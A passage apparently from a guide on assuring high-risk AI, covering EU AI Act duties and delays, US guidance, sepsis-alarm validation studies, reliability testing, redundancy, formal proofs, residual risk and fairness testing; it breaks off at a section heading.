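The provider, which for the sepsis alarm is the supplier, must ensure that the system meets all seven requirements. The hospital, as deployer, has fewer duties, which are set out in other articles. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on basic rights before they first use most systems listed in Annex III. Patients and other affected people have no duties, and they have a right to an explanation of some decisions.

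A deployer can become a provider. If the hospital retrained the alarm to work on the children's ward, it could take on all the provider duties for the modified system. Under the 2026 amendment, the original supplier would then have to help by handing over documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving technical access for testing. A hospital that plans such changes should settle the details in the purchase contract.

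Some duties already apply to AI systems of every risk level. Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to address their staff's "AI literacy", the ability to use AI with understanding. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The amended Act requires them only to take measures that support it, without having to guarantee any particular level. A hospital that offers its nurses a sensible course on the alarm has probably met this duty, even if some nurses still assume that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent.

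The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says the requirements are meant to make high-risk systems trustworthy, safe to use and respectful of basic rights. But none of the seven articles sets a numerical threshold for performance. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy without indicating whether detecting 80% of septic patients would be appropriate. Lawmakers expected technical standards to provide such details, but the standards were late.

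### Why the duties start late

The Act took effect in stages from August 2024. The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. The amended Act delays the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The European Union gives two reasons for the delay. The harmonised standards, European technical standards that companies can follow to be presumed compliant, were not ready, and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements the Act requires. Without these standards and arrangements, companies faced higher costs than lawmakers had expected. The European Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, approved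 it on 29 June. The amending law is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

The practical case for waiting is strong. If the duties for listed uses had begun in August 2026, the supplier of a tool that assesses welfare claims would have had to guess what residual risk was acceptable, and might have had to redo the work once the standards arrived. But the claim in the amendment's recitals that it does not reduce the level of protection is hard to accept for the period of the delay. A welfare claimant whom a faulty tool rejects in early 2027 can rely on data-protection and equality law, but not on the Act's requirements for testing, logs and human oversight. The new dates also do not depend on the standards being ready. The Commission is supposed to have the standards and other support in place in time, and if it fails, companies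 will face the same problem again in 2027.

Systems already on the market get further relief, because the high-risk rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A single sale before then is enough to exempt a whole model. If the supplier lawfully sells version 4.1 of the alarm to one private clinic in July 2028, it can keep selling that version to other private clinics for years without meeting Articles 9 to 15, as long as it leaves the design unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the parliament's research service, gives 2028 as the year of full effect, but older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer.

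This arrangement spares hospitals from replacing working equipment. It also gives suppliers a reason to sell a first unit before the deadline and to put off redesigns afterwards, even ones that would make the system safer. A board that buys the alarm in 2027 or 2028 should therefore write the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 into the contract instead of assuming the law will impose them.

### The dispute over regulated products

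Annex I has two sections. AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, such as aircraft, so the EU has to write similar requirements into each product's own safety law.

During the negotiations, the European Parliament proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B. Makers of medical devices and other products would then have dealt mainly with the safety laws they already knew. A negotiating paper from the Council of the European Union (2026), dated 17 April, reported no support among member states for such a "radical change". It warned that the move would largely exempt these sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and fragment the law by creating differences between sectors.

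The two sides agreed to move only machinery, so factory robots now fall under Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must take effect by 2 August 2028. If it meets that deadline, people who work beside the robots should get protection comparable to the Act's. The amendment justifies the exception by "the specific nature of machinery" and the risk of overlap between the two sets of rules. But another recital in the amendment says the Act complements product-safety laws without duplicating them, because it deals with problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. The amendment doesn't explain why overlap would be worse for robots than for medical devices, so the exception looks more like a result of bargaining than of principle.

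Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the Commission can now limit particular duties under the Act where a product's own safety law already offers equal or better protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, and until it does, the alarm's supplier will not know its exact duties.

### The American position

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that few guardrails have emerged for AI in American critical infrastructure, though AI is becoming essential to running the power grid, transport and communications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They add that a failed AI model at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, while one at a utility may cut off power or water.

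The federal government's broadest guidance, NIST's AI risk framework, is voluntary. The April 2026 concept note for its companion on critical infrastructure, called a profile, is two pages long. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, list four "stringent requirements" that the profile is to address:

- deterministic behaviour, so that the same input always produces the same output
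- explainability
- graceful degradation, so that a system under strain loses performance gradually and does not collapse
- fail-safe operation, so that a system that does fail ends up in a safe state, as a railway signal does when it turns red

Determinism is the most awkward of the four because many current AI systems, including the agents the concept note proposes for responding to cyberattacks, can give different answers to the same question. The note's examples of robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers" suggest a way around this. An operator could let an unpredictable model propose actions and have a simple, predictable controller block the dangerous ones.

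The concept note sets no thresholds and is not binding. The profile is also meant to help operators tell suppliers what they need. On the web page that accompanies the note, titled *Concept Note*, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. NIST had apparently not published a draft of the profile by early December 2026, so operators who want to follow the profile have only the note's headings to guide them.

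Federal agencies have firmer instructions about their own use of AI. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget defined AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, maintain human oversight, and offer those affected a way to appeal. They had a year to comply. After that, they were to stop using any system that fell short unless a senior official granted a waiver. These requirements resemble the EU's but bind only federal agencies, not private hospitals, state welfare offices or investor-owned power companies.

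Sector regulators cover some of the remaining uses. Banks have had guidance on the risks of faulty or misused models since 2011, and the Federal Reserve's 2026 letter, SR 26-2, continues it. Neither the letter nor the OCC's framework for examiners has the force of law. Lending law, which is binding, forbids discrimination and requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a model made the decision.

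### Three cases under both systems

The table applies these rules to the sepsis alarm and to two other hypothetical systems. One is a controller that reroutes electricity and disconnects districts to prevent a wider blackout. The other is a tool that scores applicants for housing benefit and recommends whom to refuse.

| System | EU: binding law | US: binding law | US: voluntary guidance | US: gap |
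|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Medical-device law now; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 | Medical-device law, if the alarm counts as a device | NIST framework | No general AI statute |
| Grid controller | AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 | Reliability and cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid | NIST framework and planned profile; Energy Department cloud guidance | No federal AI-specific rule for private operators |
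| Benefits tool | Data-protection and equality law now; AI Act duties from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for an unchanged older tool | Benefits law and the constitutional right to a hearing; White House rules if a federal agency uses it | NIST framework | No White House AI rules for state agencies |

The sepsis alarm is a medical device in the EU because it informs diagnosis. EU law requires an outside assessment for all but the lowest class of such software, so the alarm meets both conditions of the product route. If the supplier also sold the alarm for deciding which emergency patients doctors should see first, it would also match an entry in Annex III, and its duties could apply eight months earlier. The hospital's use of the same model to forecast antibiotic stocks would probably not be high-risk.

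In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves and need not rely mainly on the software. In 2022, the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly and listed sepsis-alert software as an example of a device. It has since revised its guidance, so the supplier should check the current version. If the alarm is a device, the supplier must meet the FDA's requirements. The White House's rules would add duties for the hospital only if a federal agency, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, ran it.

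The grid controller is high-risk under the EU's Annex III entry on electricity. It is a safety component under either test, because its purpose is to prevent harm and its failure could cut power to people on ventilators at home. A program that only forecasts demand so that a utility can buy electricity more cheaply would normally not be a safety component. The duty to assess effects on basic rights does not extend to critical infrastructure, presumably because a blackout affects everyone in a district and people don't have to apply for electricity as they do for benefits.

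An American operator of the same controller must follow binding cybersecurity standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation if the equipment belongs to the high-voltage network. These standards protect the controller against intruders but don't cover whether its model makes good decisions. Operators can also consult voluntary guidance. In September 2026, NIST released a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which covers systems that monitor or control physical equipment, and on 1 December the Energy Department published advice on cloud security for energy companies. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) points out that the department's advice mentions the binding standards only once, so an operator can't assume that following the advice satisfies the standards.

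The benefits tool is the clearest case under the EU Act. The list includes granting and refusing public benefits, and because the tool scores people from their personal data, it cannot be exempted. The authority should make sure the tool doesn't use unrelated behaviour, such as what applicants post online, because that could bring it under the ban on social scoring. Before using the tool, the authority must assess its effects on basic rights.

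American states run many benefits programmes themselves, and the White House's rules do not apply to them. A claimant's main protection there comes from older law. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, states have had to offer people a hearing before cutting off welfare payments they depend on. This right applies whether the recommendation came from a caseworker or a computer, but claimants can use it far more effectively if they know that software was involved and what data it used.

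## Showing that the system works, withstands attack and fails safely

The EU's AI Act gives no figures for accuracy, so the board and the supplier have to set their own targets for the sepsis alarm and show that version 4.1 meets them. They can measure everyday performance by counting the alarm's results, because the hospital sees about ten septic patients a week. Failures that should almost never happen, and failures that someone causes deliberately, need other kinds of evidence.

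### Setting a target and testing it

The alarm's sensitivity, the share of septic patients it detects, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of other patients it wrongly flags, is 10%. A nurse who answers an alert needs a different figure, the share of alerts that are right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. It also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have sepsis:

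share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))]

At a prevalence of 5%, this gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%, which matches the count of 400 correct alerts out of 1,350. If sepsis becomes half as common, perhaps because the hospital opens a large maternity unit, the software and its two rates stay the same.

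| Per 10,000 admissions | 500 septic patients | 250 septic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients detected | 400 | 200 |
| Septic patients missed | 100 | 50 |
| False alerts | 950 | 975 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 17% |
| Patients without an alert who have sepsis | 1 in 87 | 1 in 177 |

The alarm still detects at least 80% of septic patients and raises at most 1,000 false alerts, as the hospital claimed, but the nurse's claim that at least one alert in four is real is now false. At these detection and false-alert rates, the nurse's claim holds only where at least 4% of patients have sepsis. A supplier who quotes the share of correct alerts at another hospital should therefore also say how common sepsis was there.

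The alarm calculates a score and alerts when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold detects more septic patients but raises more false alerts. Suppliers often avoid choosing a threshold by quoting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen septic patient above a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or the prevalence of sepsis, it is useful for comparing models, but a ward can't use it to work out how many of its alerts will be false.

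A one-month trial would be too short to measure the alarm's sensitivity precisely, because the hospital would see only about 42 septic patients. If the alarm detected 34 of them (81%), its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 93%. A full year, with 500 septic patients, would narrow the margin of error to about 3.5 percentage points. Even then, the alarm would have to detect about 415 of the 500 to show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 80%. An alarm whose true sensitivity is exactly 80% would fail that test about 19 times in 20. The board could instead set the floor at 75%, which would require 391 detections. An alarm with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass that test roughly six times in seven. The board should choose the floor and the threshold before anyone sees the results, or the supplier can pick whichever combination looks best.

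### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

A supplier's figures can be far from a hospital's, as happened with a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic medical records. Epic released the model behind the alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test by outsiders on patients whom the developer did not use. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63.

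The researchers set the alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model flagged 6,971 hospital stays (18%), but only about 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 septic stays (67%). It also flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert can help most.

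Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses. That would have reduced false alerts but could not have reduced the number of missed patients. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team thought imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

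University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) describes the university's later study of 77,000 adults, which found that the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked septic patients above others 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model was probably picking up their suspicion. Such a model can score well in a test without identifying cases that doctors don't already suspect.

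Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, up from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and dropped only slightly when counting only predictions made before the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. But when each health system set its threshold to detect 60% of septic patients, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed also ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could detect a very different share of its septic patients.

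In that study the alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this by running the second version without showing its scores to staff. They covered 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system and applied three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition most common in research, 5,832 visits involved sepsis, compared with only 2,366 under the one that American hospitals use for quality reporting. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts, the model detected 82% of cases under the research definition, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

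Measured performance also depends on whether a study evaluates patients or individual predictions. Epic's model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, but most studies judge it by each patient's highest score, so a night of false alerts for one patient counts as a single error. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covered 31,951 stays in a Boston-area hospital network and used the second version of the model without local tuning. At the patient level, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

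| Version and setting | Septic patients detected | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 2, four health systems (Wong and colleagues) | 60%, by choice of threshold | 13–26% |
| Version 2, silent trial, research definition (Dutta and colleagues) | 82% | 11% |
| Version 2, no local tuning (Tuttle and colleagues) | 62% | 14.5% |

The board's alarm detects 80% of septic patients, and 30% of its alerts are correct, a higher share than any in the table. Only the silent trial detected a larger share of septic patients, and just 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A supplier who promised figures like the alarm's should expect close questioning about how it defined sepsis, when the alerts came and how it counted them.

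Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after each alert, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to spare staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that muting after early false alerts suppressed later true ones. The board should therefore test the alarm with the muting rule that the wards will use.

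Even a correct alert helps only if it leads staff to treat the patient earlier than they otherwise would have. Randomised trials have had mixed results on this. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an American trial with 598 emergency patients in which an alert, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The pharmacist may have mattered as much as the software. In a Thai hospital, alerts raised the share of septic patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. But *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* includes a trial in which septic-shock alerts made no material difference to early treatment (39.0% against 38.9%). The studies in the first review that reported an effect on deaths were not randomised,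 so they are weaker evidence.

### Unfamiliar cases and honest uncertainty

The spread between hospitals is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it meets in use. In Wong and colleagues' study, the model did worst at two large referral centres, whose patients tended to have more complicated illnesses and to develop sepsis later in their stay. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern within their hospitals. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. An average over a whole hospital would hide the model's weaker performance in intensive care, where the sickest patients are.

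Developers can look for shift before launch by testing the model on data from a hospital not used in its training, or from a later year. A silent trial at the hospital that will use the model is better, and requires little apart from time. Sheh and Stanley describe a "verified region of validity", the range of conditions for which someone has checked that a system works. The nurse's claim already sets such limits for the sepsis alarm by covering only adults on general wards with readings less than four hours old. Software can check these limits and withhold the score when a patient falls outside them. Patients and medical practice also change after launch, so these checks have to continue.

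Within its region, a model should also be calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match what happens. Of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30 should turn out to have sepsis. Without calibration, staff can't read a score as a probability. Calibration alone is not enough, though. If 5% of a hospital's patients had sepsis, a model that gave every patient a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from Epic's model does not mean a 60% risk. After they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was about five percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis. A screen that shows staff a patient's score should explain what the number means, or else show only whether the score has passed the threshold.

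A model can also abstain, giving no answer when it lacks a good basis for one. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its model's scores in a patient's first hour if a complete blood count is not yet available. This is sensible, but it can make test results look better than they are. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues had to leave them out. If the alarm detects 60% of the rest, it gives useful warning for only about 42% of all septic patients. Test results should therefore include the patients for whom the model gives no answer, and ward staff have to look after those patients without it.

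The same problem is easier to see in chatbots and other systems built on large language models, because they can produce a fluent answer to almost any question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that measures both what a model knows and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model guesses at out of all those it fails to answer correctly. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its earlier October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

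The lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' live leaderboard, *All evaluations*, are 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon and for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Suppose two models each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, one would answer about 15 of the other 25 wrongly and decline 10. At 4%, the other would answer one wrongly and decline 24. A hospital that wanted a model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses should prefer the one that declines more often, even if another model answered slightly more questions correctly. The hospital should also test the exact settings it plans to use, since Carbon's rate apparently varies with them. The leaderboard's tests cover general knowledge, so they can't replace a test on questions from the ward.

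### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose the operator of the grid controller wants to show that it disconnects the wrong district at most once in 10,000 interventions. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

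95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The operator therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten interventions a day, that would take more than eight years. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. The trials must also resemble real use and be independent, so replaying the same 1,000 storms thirty times doesn't count as 30,000 trials. If the supplier changes the model, the count should start again unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter.

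For the most dangerous systems, the testing required would take impractically long, as NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Civil aviation aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this for one computer would take three billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand computers running side by side would still need about 34 years.

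Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They calculated that if the only evidence about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify modest confidence in the next thousand hours and almost none in the next billion. They also doubted that other evidence, such as a careful development process, could supply the missing confidence, because nobody had measured how much a careful process lowers the failure rate.

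These problems affect conventional software too, but they are worse for learned models. An engineer can read a conventional program and argue that it treats whole classes of input alike, and so test only a few cases from each class. Engineers usually cannot make that argument for a large neural network.

Engineers respond mainly by relying less on the software. They add a simple device that can override the complicated part and whose behaviour they can analyse completely. The complicated part then no longer needs an extremely low failure rate. They also list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences. Aviation authorities grade software by how much harm its failure could do and require stricter development and checking for higher grades, but they don't require a measured failure rate. Operators can also introduce a system in stages, starting where a failure would do little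 damage. The board, for example, can start the alarm on one ward where nurses already check every patient for sepsis. All these methods rely partly on judgement, so a supplier who quotes a failure rate of one in a billion should have to explain which part of the figure comes from data.

### Inputs that someone has manipulated

The 3/*n* rule assumes that cases turn up as they do in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the one case in 30,000 that fails and then repeats it. Good results on ordinary patients are therefore no evidence of security.

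Article 15 of the AI Act lists several kinds of attack. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the examples from which a model learns. Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make the model give the wrong output. Other attacks extract confidential data. In a hospital, an intruder could change a few stored pulse readings to keep the alarm silent. A language model that reads doctors' letters is also vulnerable because it may follow instructions hidden in them. A nurse can also give the alarm a false reading without malice, by entering a normal temperature to get rid of a reminder.

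Sheh and Stanley call for attention to such attacks throughout an AI system's life in critical infrastructure, but their short note doesn't describe tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to checks that an assessor could carry out. It separates tests, which measure how a system behaves, from controls, which confirm that a safeguard or procedure exists. The table lists the paper's checks for Article 15 and shows how each one applies to the sepsis alarm.

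| Check | Kind | What it could mean for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | Feed it a winter surge of patients and records with extreme values |
| Drift detection | Test | Change the mix of patients and see whether the monitoring picks it up |
| Fault injection | Test | Cut the connection to the laboratory during a trial run |
| Spare components | Control | Confirm that a second server can take over |
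| Red teaming | Test | Hire people to silence the alarm for a septic patient or flood a ward with alerts |
| Human fallback | Control | Confirm that nurses have a routine for working without the alarm |
| Calibration | Test | Compare the stated risks with what happened to the patients |

The list is practical, but it is too lenient for a critical use because it classes spare components and human fallback as controls. A hospital could pass by showing a diagram of the backup server and a page in the nurses' handbook. It would learn much more by switching the alarm off on a weekday afternoon, with warning and extra staff, to see whether the backup server starts and the nurses know what to do.

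Red teams are people hired to attack a system. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but what the board can conclude from a failed one depends on the team's skill, time and access. The board should ask for all three along with the result, and should let the team see the software's design, because a determined attacker may have seen it too.

### Fallbacks and redundancy

Some machines have an obvious safe state. A lift, for example, can stop. The sepsis alarm has no such state, because staff may take silence to mean that a patient is well. If it loses its data, it should warn staff that it isn't working, and nurses should go back to checking patients at fixed times. The grid controller can't safely switch off during a storm either, but it could hold the last safe configuration and hand control to human operators, provided they have enough time and information to take over.

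A system can degrade gracefully, providing reduced service instead of shutting down. Sheh and Stanley give the example of AI that optimises a plant's operation. As conditions worsen, it performs less well but does so openly and alerts human supervisors. If the laboratory connection fails, the sepsis alarm could switch to a simple scorecard based on pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and display a notice that it is now less accurate. The supplier should measure the scorecard's accuracy, since the hospital may depend on it when conditions are at their worst.

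Redundancy, the use of several components for the same job, helps only if they don't fail together. Two copies of the same model will make the same mistakes. Separately written programs are better, but they can still fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in 1986 that 27 versions of one program, written independently by students at two universities, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were hard for everyone.

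Suppose the grid controller proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 interventions, and a simple blocking device fails to stop such an action once in 1,000 times. The operator could establish each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once in a million interventions. But suppose both rely on the same voltage sensor, and a fault in that sensor causes one in ten of the controller's errors. The blocking device would let those errors through, so a dangerous action would get through at least once in 10,000 interventions, a hundred times as often. Adding a second sensor might therefore improve safety more than improving the model.

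### What formal proofs guarantee

A formal proof can cover every input that its assumptions allow, including those an attacker would choose, which no number of trials can do. An engineer states a property of a program in mathematical language, and a computer checks each step of the proof that the program has that property. Until recently, this took too much work to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

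AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce such proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* describes one of these results, a proof that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

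That result covers only memory errors, in programs that do one thing at a time and with inputs up to a certain size. It doesn't establish that the programs calculate the right answer, and it would not stop an attacker who had stolen a password. A proof also depends on assumptions, usually that the hardware works as its makers specify. Within those limits the guarantee is complete, and memory errors are among the most common ways for attackers to break into a system.

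For the sepsis alarm, the supplier could usefully prove that a malformed record never crashes the software, that the software never treats a missing reading as zero, or that every score above the threshold produces an alert. For some models, it could also prove that a higher pulse never lowers the score. But nobody can prove that the alarm detects 80% of septic patients, because that depends on the patients as well as the software, and there is no single agreed definition of sepsis to use in the proof. The grid operator has an easier task, because the limits on voltage and current are already mathematical. It could prove that the blocking device stops every command from the AI controller that exceeds them.

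### How much residual risk to accept

After all this work, the alarm will still miss some patients. The AI Act requires the residual risk to be acceptable, which leaves the question of when a supplier may stop reducing it.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal told suppliers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the phrase to medical device law and shows that a literal reading worked badly there. In 2010, the Commission objected to a technical standard that let manufacturers take costs into account, and the standards body then clarified that they could not do so in Europe. The organisations that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document. Because one more precaution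 is always possible, companies still chose a stopping point but no longer explained it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a standard of reasonableness, which courts already apply in negligence cases. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and the usefulness that would be lost by taking it. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives, but nobody sets one because it would make cars much less useful. They suggest a strict version, which safety engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a supplier must take every precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

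Critics could object that this lets companies decide how much other people's safety is worth, when they gain from setting the value low. "As far as possible" at least signals that regulators won't tolerate corner-cutting. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that the danger is real, but reply that the same judgement is still made under the stricter phrase, only hidden in technical standards and industry custom. They want regulators and affected people to help make it. Their position seems right, because people can challenge the calculation only if it is written down.

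The enacted Article 9 lies between the two positions. It requires suppliers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's amendments, but omits the Parliament's wording that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, still interprets the final text as a form of ALARP. This reading is workable, but the article contains no test of gross disproportion, so a supplier who relies on the reading takes a legal risk until regulators or courts confirm it. Teichmann also points out that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, where even the unit of measurement is disputed.

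The alarm's supplier has a little more guidance, because the current law on medical devices defines "as far as possible" as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Suppose a lower threshold raised the alarm's sensitivity to 90% and its false-positive rate to 25%. The alarm would detect 50 more septic patients a year but produce 1,425 more false alerts, and only 16% of its alerts would be correct. If the supplier had a duty to minimise missed cases and took it literally, it would have to lower the threshold until the alarm flagged everyone and no longer distinguished septic patients from the rest.

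The board can also use ALARP to choose between precautions. Suppose an extra nursing round for patients without an alert would cost €300,000 a year and find 40 of the 100 septic patients the alarm misses. The cost would be €7,500 for each patient found, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate when a life may depend on it. Each year, a second backup server would cost €200,000 and prevent one hour of downtime. The alarm detects a septic patient about every 22 hours, so the server would save one detection in roughly 22 years, at a cost of over €4 million. The board could reasonably pay for the nursing round and refuse the server, as long as it published both calculations and let patients' representatives dispute them.

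## Checking for unfair treatment and settling conflicts between requirements

A system can meet its overall target and still fail one group much more often than another, such as when the sepsis alarm reaches its 80% target but misses 40% of septic surgical patients, compared with 15% of septic medical patients. The board will see such a gap only if it tests the system on each group separately.

### Planning the test

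The board should choose the groups before anyone sees the results, because comparing enough groups will turn up some gap by chance. It can start with the characteristics that equality law protects, such as sex, age, ethnicity and disability, and add groups for medical reasons, such as surgical patients or people whose drugs slow their pulse. It should also check combinations of these groups, because an alarm could do well for women on average and for older patients on average, and still miss sepsis in older women. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites earlier work showing that an audit of a few subgroups can overlook unfairness to others.

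The type of error to compare between groups depends on what a flag leads to. For the sepsis alarm, the serious error is a missed case, because an alert leads to a blood test and perhaps early treatment. A flag from the housing-benefit tool leads to a refusal, so a false flag is the serious error there. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) likewise considers differences in false-positive rates a justified concern when a system imposes burdens, such as denying bail.

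Unequal performance is hard to detect in small groups. If a minority makes up 10% of the hospital's admissions and gets sepsis as often as everyone else, the board will see about 50 septic patients from it in a year. A measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way. If the alarm detects 70% of this group's cases and 80% of other patients' cases, the board would need about 180 septic patients from the group to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. Seeing that many would take more than three years. The board could combine results from several hospitals. It should not report "no significant difference" after one year as if that meant equal treatment.

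### Three measures and a dispute over bail

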